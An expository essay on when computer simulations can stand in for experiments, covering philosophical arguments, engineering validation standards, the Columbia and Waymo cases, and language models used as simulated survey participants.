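The bacteria in the flasks are made of almost the same material as the disease-causing strains and are very unlike most fossil animals. This makes the inference to the disease-causing strains look safer, but it doesn't tell us whether the inference to fossil animals is sound. Lenski and his colleagues argued that the inference to fossil animals depends on whether a natural population has used up its existing variation and whether helpful mutations are rare enough to arrive one at a time. Parker and Winsberg conclude more generally that the system studied and the system it stands for have to be alike in the respects that affect the answer. This likeness sometimes comes from a shared material and sometimes from a good set of equations.

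Sherrilyn Roush (2017), in *The epistemic superiority of experiment to simulation*, agrees that material similarity is the wrong test but still thinks that experiments have an advantage. She attributes this advantage to natural kinds, which are groups whose members share many properties, including undiscovered ones. Her example is jade, a name for two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Green jadeite looks more like green nephrite than like lavender jadeite, but measuring lavender jadeite would better predict green jadeite's specific gravity because they are the same mineral.

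When Ernest Rutherford used gold samples to argue that atoms have a nucleus, he could assume that other gold would behave like his samples in the relevant respects without knowing what those respects were. He needed a further assumption to extend the result to lead and hydrogen. Someone simulating the same experiment would have to specify what is inside an atom. Roush concludes that a simulation is inferior to the corresponding experiment when all else is equal and the researcher wants to answer a specific question about the actual world.

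A simulation and an experiment are seldom equal in all other respects. Parker and Winsberg mention the weather, where a good simulation can be more reliable than a laboratory experiment on real air and water. Roush answers that this compares the simulation only with experiments we are able to do, and that a comparable experiment we can't do might still be better. Her answer is correct but of little use to a forecaster. It is more useful to researchers who can choose between the two methods, because it implies that they should prefer the experiment when they know least about which properties matter. They still have to make sure that the sample and the target are of the same kind for the question at hand. For example, students in a laboratory market may not trade the way professional traders do, even though both groups are human.

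### Surprise and confounding

Morgan also holds that a simulation can surprise researchers with a result they didn't expect, but only an experiment can confound them by producing a result they cannot explain with the theory they started from. The return of the energy at Los Alamos surprised Fermi, but the rule for the springs fully accounted for it.

In three of Lenski's twelve populations of bacteria, the mutation rate had risen about a hundredfold after 10,000 generations. Most new mutations do harm, so one might have expected the rate in a well-adapted population to stay the same or fall. It rose because some bacteria had acquired gene variants that interfere with DNA repair. In bacteria that don't exchange genes, such a variant stays with any helpful mutation that occurs in the same cell and spreads with it. A program with a fixed mutation rate could not have produced this result, though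 one that included repair genes could have, if its author had thought of them.

Parke objects that simulators are often thoroughly surprised, because they can't foresee all the consequences of their own assumptions and often use code that other people wrote. She also thinks a researcher's state of mind is a poor basis for distinguishing the two methods, since the same result might surprise a student but not her supervisor.

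Adrian Currie has tried to repair Morgan's distinction by defining surprise without reference to psychology. For him, a surprise is a result that genuinely advances knowledge, and experiments are distinctive because their surprises come from bringing theoretical knowledge into contact with the world. Arnold reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. He doubts that experiments surprise people in any special way, and says that Morgan's contrast is really about new data.

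A simulation can provide new knowledge without new data. Arnold's example is a study of hydrogen in outer space by Goumans and Kästner, who simulated atoms tunnelling, or passing through an energy barrier they lack the energy to climb. They concluded that tunnelling contributes to the build-up of hydrogen molecules there. The reaction is too slow at such low temperatures for anyone to measure its rate in a laboratory, and before the simulation there was much less reason to believe the conclusion. But the result came entirely from quantum mechanics and the modelling assumptions, without any influence from actual hydrogen in space.

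### Over-control

Beisbart turns this difference into an argument against the view that a simulation is an experiment on its target. He has simpler objections too, since a person who simulates a star neither intervenes on the star nor observes it. The argument from over-control has more to say about what simulations can prove. It has four steps:

1. Someone who runs an experiment wants to learn how a system reacts to what they do to it.
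2. They can't learn this if the assumptions they need in order to run the experiment already imply the result. Beisbart calls this situation over-control.
3. A program and its inputs imply its output, as long as the computer works properly.
4. The results of simulations are therefore over-controlled, and a simulation is not an experiment on its target.

His example is the experiment of Albert Michelson and Edward Morley. Many physicists in the 1880s believed that light travels through an invisible substance called the ether, and that the earth moves through it. The apparatus split a beam of light, sent the two halves along paths at right angles, and brought them together again to form a pattern of light and dark bands. On the ether theory, turning the apparatus by 90 degrees should move the pattern by

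shift = 2Lv² / λc²

where L is the length of each path, λ is the wavelength of the light, c is the speed of light and v is the earth's speed through the ether. With paths of 11 metres, a wavelength of 0.00000055 metres and a speed of 30 kilometres a second, which is the earth's speed around the sun, the shift is about 0.4 of the distance between bands. In 1887 Michelson and Morley found less than a twentieth of that.

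Michelson and Morley needed many assumptions about mirrors, wavelengths and the effects of temperature to interpret the interference fringes, but none of these implied what the shift would be. A program written to replace their experiment would need a value for v, the Earth's speed through the ether. The shift would come out at 0.4 of a fringe if the programmer entered 30 kilometres a second, and at zero if they entered zero. Running the program couldn't show which value is right, because the programmer has to supply it.

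Step 2 concerns what the assumptions logically imply, and it does not require nature to be unpredictable. The laws of physics may have fixed the position of the bands in advance, but Michelson and Morley did not have to know those laws to run the experiment. The same applies when scientists know the laws. An engineer who has the right equations for a fluid but cannot solve them may pump the fluid through a pipe to see how it flows. The experiment is not over-controlled, because someone who had never heard of the equations could run it in the same way.

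Beisbart argues that researchers rely on a simulation's assumptions to settle its result, even though they usually can't foresee that result and wouldn't bother to run the simulation if they could. This is a reply to the objection that such a connection seems unrealistic when nobody can predict the output. Researchers trust the output because they trust what went into the program, and this makes sense only if the output follows from what went in.

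Winsberg makes the subtler objection that what we learn from a simulation of a fluid need not already be contained in the theory of fluids, because the program also includes approximations, tricks and borrowed code. Arnold accepts that the program contains more than the theory, but points out that the result still comes only from the theory and these additions. Both seem to be right, since the program as a whole determines the result and the theory may determine only part of it. In the dispute over supercooled water, for example, the absence of a second liquid followed from the Berkeley program, including its faulty starting velocities, but not from the model of water that the program was meant to run.

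Programs that draw random numbers are no exception, even though two Monte Carlo runs can give different results. The random numbers come from the computer, and the target does not influence them. Beisbart adds that researchers normally care only about features of the result that the random variation hardly affects. When a program estimates π from random points, for example, the digits that settle as it adds more points follow from the shape of the circle. In other programs, chance is part of the theory, as when simulated households move in random order. The assumptions then imply how often each result will occur over many runs, but not the result of any one run.

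Physical simulations are different, and Beisbart leaves them out of his main argument. Stephen Hawking predicted in the 1970s that black holes give off faint radiation. For a black hole as heavy as the sun, this radiation would be roughly a hundred million times colder than the background radiation in space, so astronomers have little hope of detecting it. In 1981 Bill Unruh suggested studying a fluid that flows faster than sound. Such a fluid traps sound as a black hole traps light, and should give off matching radiation. Jeff Steinhauer reported observing this in an ultracold gas in 2016. Thébault (2016), in *What Can We Learn From Analogue Experiments?*, argues that such a result can count as evidence about black holes if physicists have good theoretical reasons to link the two systems. Those reasons are open to dispute, but the gas, unlike a program built on Hawking's calculation, could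 have failed to radiate no matter what Steinhauer assumed.

Beisbart concedes that his argument may have a weak point, because it is not always clear which assumptions an experiment requires. An experimenter who discards every reading outside the expected range, for example, has assumed much of the result. But that experiment would be badly designed, and someone running a simulation cannot avoid the problem by designing a better program.

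### What a simulation can refute

A simulation cannot by itself refute the assumptions it runs on, because its output is always something those assumptions imply. The cosmologist did reject her starting distribution of matter after a simulation, but only because she already knew from astronomers' observations that real galaxies differ from the simulated ones.

A simulation can count against a different claim if its own assumptions have independent support. Suppose someone announces that an asteroid will hit the earth in 2050, but a simulation of its orbit shows it passing a million kilometres away. We should believe the simulation, because centuries of observation support the laws of motion it uses. Without that support, we would have two conflicting claims, and writing one as a program would not make it more credible.

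Claims about mathematics are an exception. The physicists' expectation was about what the equation implied, so the run at Los Alamos could contradict it without any measurement of a real string.

Arnold calls a hypothesis fundamental if known facts and laws imply neither it nor its opposite. Only an experiment or observation can test such a hypothesis. Kepler's laws of planetary motion were fundamental when he proposed them, but stopped being so once Newton's theory of gravity implied them. Anyone who trusts Newton's theory can now check them by calculation. A theory being tested normally contains at least one fundamental hypothesis, so simulating it can produce predictions but cannot show whether they are true.

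Some laboratory work doesn't test anything fundamental either. Von Neumann, for example, regarded some experiments, such as those in wind tunnels, as a substitute for calculation, and Arnold thinks a good enough computer could replace this kind of experiment without loss. The comparison between simulation and experiment therefore works best for experiments in which nobody is questioning the theory.

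### Models of experiments

If simulations aren't experiments, their close resemblance to experiments needs another explanation. Beisbart suggests that many simulations model a possible experiment. For example, traffic planners imitate an intervention when they feed different numbers of cars into a simulated road network. The program imitates the road's reaction, and the planners imitate an observation when they look at the resulting queues. Beisbart compares a modelled experiment to fake snow, which resembles snow but isn't a kind of snow.

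Some simulations model an experiment that nobody could carry out. A cosmologist can change the distribution of matter in a simulated early universe, which Beisbart says would correspond to an experiment that only God could perform. Other simulations do not model an experiment at all, because they start from the actual state of a system and follow its actual course without imitating an intervention.

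On this view, we can learn about the world from a simulation if its model reproduces the system's reaction well enough. The view does not support the idea that simulation is always the weaker method. Planetary orbits are a counterexample, because simulations of them are more accurate than any experiment. Nobody can move Jupiter to see what happens to Mars, and a tabletop model would respond mainly to the earth's gravity. But astronomers know the relevant laws, masses and positions very well, so they can calculate the effect instead.

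Confidence in a simulation of planetary orbits rests on the laws it uses, and Newton's laws give a slightly wrong orbit for Mercury. The point where Mercury comes closest to the sun shifts by about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory implies. Even a perfect simulation of Newton's laws would have repeated this error on every run. Astronomers found it by observing Mercury, and Einstein explained it in 1915 with a new theory of gravity.

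### Four conditions under which the comparison fails

Before treating a simulated result like a laboratory one, a researcher can check for four problems, any of which would invalidate the comparison.

1. The program already contains the disputed claim. In the early 1800s, physicists disagreed about whether light was a wave or a stream of particles. Thomas Young passed light through two narrow openings and got a row of bright and dark bands, as one would expect from overlapping waves. A program that treated light as waves would have produced the bands, and one that treated it as particles travelling in straight lines would have produced two bright patches, so each side could have claimed success. To check for this problem, replace the disputed claim in the program with its rival. If the result changes to the one the rival predicts, the simulation can't decide between them, although it has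 shown where an experiment should look.

2. Nobody knows the governing laws. Parke gives the example of new combinations of drugs, for which she would currently trust tests on mice, or better still on human volunteers, over a simulation of the human body. Suppose that two drugs each lower blood pressure by 10 points. If their effects add up, the combination lowers it by 20. If both act on the same mechanism and one alone is enough to exhaust it, the combination lowers it by only 10. The programmer has to choose a rule, while a volunteer's body combines the drugs correctly without anyone knowing the rule. Arnold sees the same problem in much of social science, where simulators seldom have a well-tested theory to start from, and contrasts it with quantum chemistry, where they do.

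3. The program leaves out a relevant cause. The shock-wave programs that Winsberg describes ignore viscosity, which may do no harm if the question is where the shock creates vortices in the gas. If the question is how long small vortices last, the omission matters a great deal, because viscosity is what wears them down. The simulated vortices might still fade, since a coarse grid can have a similar effect, but then the rate would depend on the grid. Real gas has its viscosity whether or not the experimenter remembers it. This is the hardest of the four problems to detect, because a list of the causes in a program does not include the ones that nobody thought of.

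4. Somebody has tuned the model to the result. If the cosmologist keeps changing her starting distribution until the simulated galaxies cluster as real ones do, the final match is no evidence for her theory of how galaxies form, unless she can show that the theory might have failed to match at every setting. She needs to compare the simulation with something that she didn't use for tuning, such as how galaxies clustered several billion years ago. Experimenters can create the same problem, which is why only one of the two concentrations that Pusey and van Megen compared for their plastic spheres was a real test of the simulations.

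## When a simulation may stand in for an experiment

A simulation with none of these four problems may still be too inaccurate to replace an experiment. How accurate it has to be depends on how the result will be used. A street map is accurate enough for finding a house but not for deciding where to dig for a gas pipe. Validation is therefore always for a stated purpose, and NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) defines it "from the perspective of the intended uses".

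*Use of the FDA nozzle model to illustrate validation techniques* has an example from medical engineering. Blood flows through a nozzle, a channel whose width varies, and a simulation predicts the shear stress. This is the drag between neighbouring layers of fluid, and it can damage red blood cells if it gets too high. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the cells begin to break at 150 pascals and the simulation has been wrong by up to 20 pascals in earlier comparisons with experiments. If it predicts 60, the engineers can rely on it, because even an error twice as large would leave the stress below 150. If it predicts 140, they can't, even though the simulation is just as accurate, because an error of 20 could mean that the true stress is above 150.

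### From the decision to the data

Engineers therefore start with the decision and work back to the evidence they need. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers' standard *Assessing Credibility of Computational Modeling through Verification and Validation* (2018), usually called V&V 40, provides a framework for doing this with medical devices. *In silico trials* (Viceconti, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2021) explains the framework step by step.

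The engineers first write down the question they have to answer and the simulation's role in answering it, alongside any laboratory tests, animal studies or clinical trials. That role can be small. ASME (2026) applies V&V 40 to the tibial tray, the plate in an artificial knee that sits on top of the shin bone. The simulation has to identify the tray size that would do worst in a fatigue test, so that the manufacturer knows which size to test physically. Its predictions of how long each tray lasts could all be wrong, provided that it identifies the weakest size.

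Next, they name the quantity they need and the largest error they can accept in it. The nozzle example suggests that they can set this limit by comparing the likely error with how far the prediction is from the point where the decision would change. As with an experiment, they should do this before they see the data.

Once researchers have checked that the program computes its model correctly, they test the parts of the simulation separately, because errors in different parts can cancel. If one part makes the stress in a nozzle 20% too high and another makes it 20% too low, the result is 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96 of the true value, an error of only 4%. In a different nozzle where the second error disappears, the prediction will be 20% too high. CiPA, an international project that began in 2013, starts from parts that laboratories can measure. Laboratories record how a new drug affects several of the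 channels that carry electric current in human heart cells, and a simulation combines these measurements to estimate whether the drug could cause a dangerous heart rhythm.

The engineers then test the whole simulation on data they did not use to tune it. NASA asks, at a minimum, that the range of uncertainty around the simulated result overlap the range around the measured one. This is a weak requirement on its own, because a vaguer prediction passes more easily. A prediction of 100 give or take 40 overlaps a measurement of 135 give or take 5. A prediction of 125 give or take 3 does not, though it is much closer. If the engineers had decided beforehand to accept an error of up to 20, they would reject the first prediction and keep the second.

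Finally, they state how far the intended use lies from the conditions they tested. Viceconti and colleagues describe a model that predicts how bone will grow or waste away around an artificial hip. Engineers might validate it by loading a synthetic bone on a laboratory bench and measuring how much the bone deforms. But patients have living bones of many shapes, and they walk, climb stairs and fall. The bench test also measures deformation rather than growth, which is what the surgeon wants to know about. Even if the model matches the bench test perfectly, the engineers still have to argue that neither difference matters much.

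NASA requires a warning on results from a simulation used outside the range in which it has matched data. The warning must give the limit, how far the user exceeded it, and how this might affect the results.

The standard grew partly out of the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* in 2003. A piece of insulating foam struck the left wing during launch, and while the crew was in orbit, engineers used a program called Crater to estimate the damage to the heat-resistant tiles. Tests had supported Crater's estimates for fragments of about 3 cubic inches, but this piece was about 400 times larger. Crater predicted damage deeper than the tiles were thick. The engineers discounted this because Crater had overestimated the damage in tests with small fragments, but they had no evidence that it would do the same for a large one. The foam had in fact hit the carbon panels on the wing's front edge, which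 Crater did not model. The shuttle broke up on its return, killing all seven astronauts.

### How much evidence is enough

V&V 40 bases the amount of evidence on two things: how much the decision depends on the simulation, and how bad the consequences would be if the decision were wrong. NASA uses the same two and offers projects a grid that they can adapt:

| Influence of the simulation | Negligible consequence | Minor | Moderate | Significant | Catastrophic |
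|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling | Green | Yellow | Red | Red | Red |
| Significant | Green | Yellow | Yellow | Red | Red |
| Moderate | Green | Yellow | Yellow | Yellow | Red |
| Minor | Green | Green | Green | Yellow | Yellow |
| Negligible | Green | Green | Green | Green | Yellow |

A simulation has controlling influence when it is the only evidence, and negligible influence when there are ample data from the real system. Catastrophic consequences include death, permanent disability and the loss of a spacecraft. A project should follow the whole standard in the red cells. In the yellow cells, its managers and NASA's technical authority decide together, and in the green cells there is no pressing reason to follow the standard.

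The same program can belong in different cells, depending on how it is used. If engineers simulate two parachutes to decide which to test first, a mistake wastes a little of their time. The program belongs in the top right-hand cell when it provides their only evidence that a parachute carrying a crew will open above Mars.

NASA also grades the evidence from 0 to 4. For validation, level 1 requires only a sound design on paper. At level 2, some of the important outputs match measurements from a similar system. At level 3, all the important outputs match measurements from the real system in a representative environment, and at level 4, every output matches the real system in its real environment, over its whole range of operation. At levels 2 to 4, a more detailed simulation that has already reached that level can replace the measurements. Each project sets its own minimum levels and has to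 report any shortfall to the people making the decision.

The grid and the levels conflict. A simulation has controlling influence only when nobody has data from the real system in its real environment, but level 4 depends on such data, so the simulations that most need the best evidence can't have it. Engineers can reproduce some of the real conditions, for example by opening the real parachute high in the earth's atmosphere, where the air is as thin as on Mars, but they have to rely on theory for the rest.

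Regulators have adopted the same approach. FDA's *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023) recommends it to companies that offer simulations as evidence about their devices. The guidance covers models built on physics or other known mechanisms, whereas NASA's (2026) handbook to its standard also has advice on AI models. FDA's *Workflow for Assessing the Credibility of Patient-Specific Modeling in Medical Device Software* (2025) acknowledges that V&V 40, which was designed around bench tests, is harder to apply to models of individual patients that researchers validate with clinical data. Engineers set the pressure and flow in a bench test, but they often have to estimate both in a patient.

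### Trusting a result that nobody can check

People mostly want a simulation to stand in for an experiment where they have few measurements, so the comparison with data can't be the only reason to trust it. Winsberg has tried to identify the other reasons. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he describes the knowledge that simulations produce as downward, motley and autonomous. A simulation of the inside of a thunderstorm is an example.

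Knowledge from a storm simulation is downward because it goes from accepted theory, here the laws of fluid motion, to a particular storm. Philosophers of science had mostly studied the opposite direction, from observations up to theories. Working downward is possible only if nobody is questioning the theory, since a program's assumptions already settle its result. The knowledge is motley because it also depends on rough rules for raindrops, mathematical tricks, borrowed code, the computer itself and much trial and error. It is autonomous because the simulation shows winds where there were no instruments, so observations can't fully confirm the result.

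Roman Frigg and Julian Reiss objected in 2009 that none of this is new. Pencil-and-paper models also apply theories to particular cases, mix in approximations and go beyond the available data. Frigg and Reiss thought that trust in a simulation depends on two separate questions: whether the computer solves the equations closely enough, which is a matter for mathematicians, and whether the equations describe the target, which is a question about any model.

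Winsberg replied that simulation is new in having all three features at once. He also denied that the two questions are separate, because modellers sometimes choose equations whose errors cancel those in the calculation. Durán describes how the philosopher Paul Humphreys answered differently, pointing out that no one can follow all the steps that matter to a simulation's result. By contrast, a patient reader can check every line of a pencil-and-paper model.

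Winsberg's second reply matters to engineers even if they leave the question of novelty to philosophers. A finer grid should improve a simulation, but switching to one may remove an error that was cancelling another, so engineers need to validate the simulation again after the switch.

Winsberg's account fits physics better than social science, as Parker has noted and Winsberg accepts. Without an established theory behind it, a simulation of households choosing where to live is a poor substitute for an experiment, even if its output closely resembles a real city.

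In 1994, Oreskes, Kristin Shrader-Frechette and Kenneth Belitz gave a deeper reason for disliking the word "validation". They argued that nobody can show a model of a natural system to be true. Groundwater, for example, flows through rock that geologists can sample in only a few places, so every model of it depends on unmeasured values. Different models can also match the same data, as the two theories of forgetting did at 10 seconds. Oreskes and her colleagues concluded that matching the data can only confirm a model to some degree.

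NASA's definition avoids part of this objection because it requires only enough accuracy for a stated use. It doesn't help when that use lies outside the tested range, where models that matched the same data are most likely to disagree.

In 2008 Parker complained that the evaluation of simulations often consists of "little more than side-by-side comparisons of simulation output and observational data". Such a comparison may show that two weather maps look alike, but not what the likeness proves. She proposed that modellers borrow the idea of a severe test from Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, and ask whether the simulation would probably have given a different result if the hypothesis were false.

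Suppose the hypothesis is that the stress in the nozzle stays below 150 pascals, and the simulation predicts 100. If the hypothesis is false, the true stress is at least 150, so the simulation is at least 50 too low. If the simulation's errors have a standard deviation of 10, an error that large would happen less than once in a million times, and the prediction is very strong evidence for the hypothesis. If the standard deviation is 40, it could happen about 11% of the time. A picture of the simulated flow beside the real one might look equally convincing in both cases.

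This calculation treats the errors as random, but a simulation that leaves out a cause produces the same error on every run. Parker therefore also wants modellers to list the errors typical of their kind of simulation and look for each one.

### Seventy-two fatal crashes

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, wanted to know whether its cars would avoid fatal crashes. Nobody can stage such crashes with real people, and waiting for them takes a very long time. If human drivers cause r deaths per mile, a fleet with no deaths at all has to drive

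−ln(0.05) / r

miles to show with 95% confidence that its own rate is lower. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, made this calculation in 2016 with the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. They got 275 million miles.

In 2021 John Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo published a simulated alternative. They reconstructed 72 fatal crashes that had happened between 2008 and 2017 in Chandler, Arizona, a suburb where Waymo operated. Then they replaced one of the vehicles with a simulated car under the control of Waymo's driving software. Sometimes it took the place of the vehicle that had started the trouble, and sometimes that of a vehicle that had to respond. Some crashes allowed both, so there were 91 simulations:

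| Role of the Waymo car | Simulations | Crash avoided | Crash less severe | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Started the trouble | 52 | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| Had to respond | 39 | 32 | 4 | 3 |

In the three cases with no change, another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind.

The 52 successes out of 52 did not come from a severe test. People who start fatal crashes are often speeding, drunk or running a red light. Software that keeps to the speed limit and stops at red lights would avoid many of these crashes even if it drove badly in other ways. The other 39 simulations are harder to pass because the danger comes from somebody else. They also depend more on auxiliary assumptions, such as the vehicles' exact speeds and what the other driver would have done if the Waymo car had braked earlier than the original car did.

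Waymo's cars have since driven far enough to provide real data on injuries. In 2025, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues, also at Waymo, published a peer-reviewed study in *Traffic Injury Prevention* comparing the cars with human drivers on similar roads in the same areas. It covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver, up to January 2025. Waymo's cars had roughly 0.8 injury-reported crashes per million miles, against about 4 for the human drivers, a reduction of around 80%. For collisions between vehicles at intersections, the reduction was 96%. Waymo's own figures for 127 million miles, up to September 2025, show a similar overall reduction.

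The crash data in the 2025 comparison come from reports companies must file with the federal road safety regulator, so outsiders can check them. The mileage comes from Waymo. The figure for human drivers is partly an estimate, because people don't report every minor injury to the police.

The road data and the simulations both indicate that the software avoids many crashes that human drivers have. Kusano and colleagues found clear reductions in injury crashes at intersections and in those involving pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, but no clear reduction in front-to-rear collisions. A careful driver can do little about being hit from behind, and this result also matches the simulations, in which those were the crashes that the car could not change.

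The comparison can't confirm the simulated success rate, however, because the two studies measure different things. Let h be the rate at which human drivers crash, a the share of those crashes that the software would avoid, and n the rate of new crashes that a human driver would not have had, such as one that follows when a car brakes hard for a plastic bag. The rate for the driverless cars is then

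w = (1 − a)h + n

Replaying human crashes can estimate a, but it can't estimate n, because the sample contains only crashes that human drivers had. Driving on real roads measures w, which includes both a and n.

The simulated car avoided 84 of 91 fatal crashes in one suburb, or 92%. That percentage can't be applied to the other study's rate of 4 injury crashes per million miles, which covers injuries of every severity in several cities. We therefore can't conclude that about 0.3 of those crashes per million miles would remain and that the other 0.5 would be new.

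The road data are also weak evidence about deaths, which were the subject of the simulations, because at the national rate, 56.7 million miles would lead to less than one death on average. Crashes with serious injuries fell by about 85%, but this figure is based on very few crashes.

Someone deciding whether to allow driverless taxis should therefore give the road data much more weight than the simulations. The road data are good evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile, and that evidence doesn't depend on the simulated crashes in Chandler. To validate the simulations, Waymo would need to compare the same quantity in simulation and on the road. It could reconstruct dangerous situations its cars have encountered, without using the cars' own responses, and check whether the simulated car brakes and swerves as the real one did. AI developers who replay old conversations to forecast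 a new model's behaviour can make a similar check once the model is in use.

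## Language models as stand-ins for human participants

Many social scientists now try out a planned study on simulated people before they recruit real ones. The simulator is a large language model, a program trained on a vast amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. If the text describes a person and ends with a survey question, the continuation is an answer that such a person might give. Researchers call a set of these answers a silicon sample. Market research companies such as Ipsos and Qualtrics sell similar products to supplement or replace real respondents.

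The practice began with attempts to repeat old experiments, and *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (2022) describes four such attempts. Models that were recent at the time reproduced the known findings in three, including Stanley Milgram's study of obedience. In the fourth, which tests whether the average of many people's guesses is close to the truth, some models' individual guesses were far more accurate than people's.

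### How a simulated study works

Suppose researchers want to know whether reading a short text about local flooding makes people more willing to support a carbon tax. They give a language model a persona, which is a short description of an imaginary participant, with details such as age, education, ethnicity and political party. They add the text and ask how strongly this person would support the tax, on a scale from 0 to 100. For the control group, they leave the text out. The model's output is partly random, to a degree controlled by a setting called temperature, so the same persona can produce different answers. If the answers average 58 for 1,000 personas with the text and 50 for 1,000 without it, the estimated effect is 8 points.

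The flooding study resembles an agent-based simulation, except that nobody has written down how the agents decide. In Schelling's model of segregation, a programmer can delete the households' preference for similar neighbours and see the clusters disappear. The flooding study has no explicit rule that can be removed in this way. The 8 points might come from something the model has learned about how fear changes opinions, from reports of similar experiments in its training text, or from a tendency to agree with whatever the prompt contains. Because the simulation doesn't implement a theory of persuasion, it can't show what such a theory predicts. It uses the language model as a stand-in without a trusted theory, and only a comparison with real experiments can justify relying on it.

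The simulator Centaur has the same limitation. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024; published in *Nature* in 2025) built it by further training an existing language model on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. They report that it predicts the choices of new participants better than existing psychological models do.

One of the experiments is a game called the two-step task. A player picks one of two spaceships, each of which usually flies to its own planet but sometimes to the other one, and looks for treasure on arrival. Suppose the first ship flies to the wrong planet and the player finds treasure there. A player who repeats what worked will take the first ship again, while a player who plans ahead will take the second, because it usually goes to that planet. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) acknowledges that Centaur reproduces the human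 mixture of planners and repeaters, but objects that the model has no explicit mechanism for planning. Centaur's score for predicting individual choices in the task is 0.51, which means it typically gave the person's actual choice a probability of about 60%, compared with 50% for guessing.

*Not Even Wrong* (2025) concludes that Centaur may lead to a unified model of behaviour but not of cognition, because it proposes no mechanisms. This is a serious objection if the aim is to explain how people plan, but it matters much less if the aim is only to forecast the result of an upcoming experiment, because forecasts are judged by their accuracy.

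### Average effects

*Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to simulate the participants in 70 preregistered survey experiments, which covered 476 effects and 105,165 people in representative samples of Americans. The predicted effects correlated with the real ones at 0.85, which equalled or beat people's forecasts. The correlation was about as high for unpublished studies, which GPT-4 could not have read about. *Nature* published an expanded version of the paper in July 2026.

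As in parameter recovery, a high correlation can hide a bias. Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, points out that GPT-4 predicted effects about twice as large as the true ones. If researchers use a predicted effect of 8 points in a power calculation and the true effect is 4, they will recruit a quarter of the people they need, and an experiment designed for 80% power will have about 29%. Human forecasters overestimate effects too, according to *Der berechenbare Mensch*, a report on the study in the German newspaper taz.

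The predictions were much less accurate for 15 very large studies that included field experiments, which measure what people do in ordinary life. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) reports 78% accuracy on 276 field experiments, but these came from well-known economics papers, so some of the results may have been in the model's training data. The model was less accurate on experiments about ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas.

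GPT-4 also had difficulty predicting how effects differ between groups. Suppose the text about flooding raises support by 2 points among men and 6 among women, and the model predicts 4 for both. The average is right, but the model predicts no difference between men and women. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025), a paper by Jacy Anthis and colleagues that defends simulated participants, lists low correlations for such differences among the limits of the 2024 results. A campaign could still use the predictions to choose the best single message, but they would be little help in choosing a different message for each group.

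### Individuals

Some researchers try to simulate a particular person by giving the model a great deal of information about them, and call the result a digital twin. An early study built twins of more than 1,000 people from two-hour interviews. It reported that the twins predicted people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people matched their own answers when they retook the survey.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran a much broader test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They already had answers from about 2,000 Americans to more than 500 questions on personality, reasoning, economic preferences and other subjects. They invited these people to take part in 19 new preregistered studies with 164 outcomes, gave the same questions to the twins, and compared each twin's answers with those of the person it represented. Accuracy is one minus the average gap between the two answers,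 as a share of the scale's range. On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 when the person answered 5 scores 0.83.

| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with real answers |
|---|---|---|
| None, with answers picked at random | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| None, with the same prompt for everyone | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

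The model's accuracy of 75% is only 12 points above the 63% that random answers get. Adding the 500 answers to 14 demographic facts barely improved accuracy, but it did improve the correlation. Peng and colleagues explain this with an example. Suppose two people with similar backgrounds rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins built from demographics might both answer 3, while twins built from the full record might answer 3 and 5. Every twin is off by one point, but those built from the full record put the two people in the right order.

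The twins' average answer was not very accurate either. It differed from the human average by about 0.35 standard deviations, roughly the error to expect when estimating that average from ten real people.

The twins' answers also varied less than the humans' for 154 of the 164 outcomes, which would make a power calculation even more misleading. If the simulated effect is twice the real one and the standard deviation of the simulated answers is half that of real answers, the calculated sample will be a sixteenth of the right size.

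Peng and colleagues tried several other base models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Centaur, and none did better overall than GPT-4.1, which they had used for the main results. Accuracy was higher for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views. This weakens one reason to use silicon samples, which is that they might stand in for people who are hard to recruit.

### Realistic answers and wrong effects

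Researchers who have no experiment to compare a simulation with often check whether the simulated answers look like real ones. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, tested whether this check is a good substitute for the comparison. They had three language models simulate each participant in an international experiment, in which 59,508 people in 62 countries received one of 11 interventions about climate change or none.

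The language models' simulated answers differed from the real ones by an average of 24 to 26 points on a 100-point scale. Two ordinary regression models trained on human answers did about as well, with average errors of 23 to 24 points. But the language models were less accurate in estimating the effects of the interventions, with errors of around 9 points, compared with about 4 for the regressions. Across countries, the correlation between errors in the answers and errors in the effects was only 0.10.

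An effect is the difference between the treated and control groups, so an error that is the same in both groups cancels out. If every simulated answer is 25 points too high, the simulated effect is still right. If the treated group's answers are 4 points too high and the control group's are 4 points too low, the answers are much closer to the real ones, but the effect is wrong by 8 points.

Li and Ji then chose the prompt that produced the most realistic answers in the control group, as a researcher without experimental results would. This prompt, which included real answers from similar people, made the estimated effects less accurate in eight of nine comparisons. With one model, the error for environmental action rose from 8 points to 44. A prompt that told the model to reason from a psychological theory of environmental values made the estimates more accurate in eight of nine comparisons,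 but a researcher using this method would not have chosen it because its answers were not consistently more realistic.

The errors were largest for what people did, as opposed to what they believed. Among real participants, belief in climate change and environmental action correlated at only 0.11. In GPT-4o-mini's answers, the correlation was 0.39 with the basic prompt and 0.75 with the theory-based one. Li and Ji then told the model that behaviour usually changes less than attitudes do. The error in the effect on action fell by 2 points for one intervention, hardly changed for another and rose by 8 for a third. With a language model, they could only change the instructions and see what happened, whereas in an agent-based program they could have changed the rule that connects belief to action.

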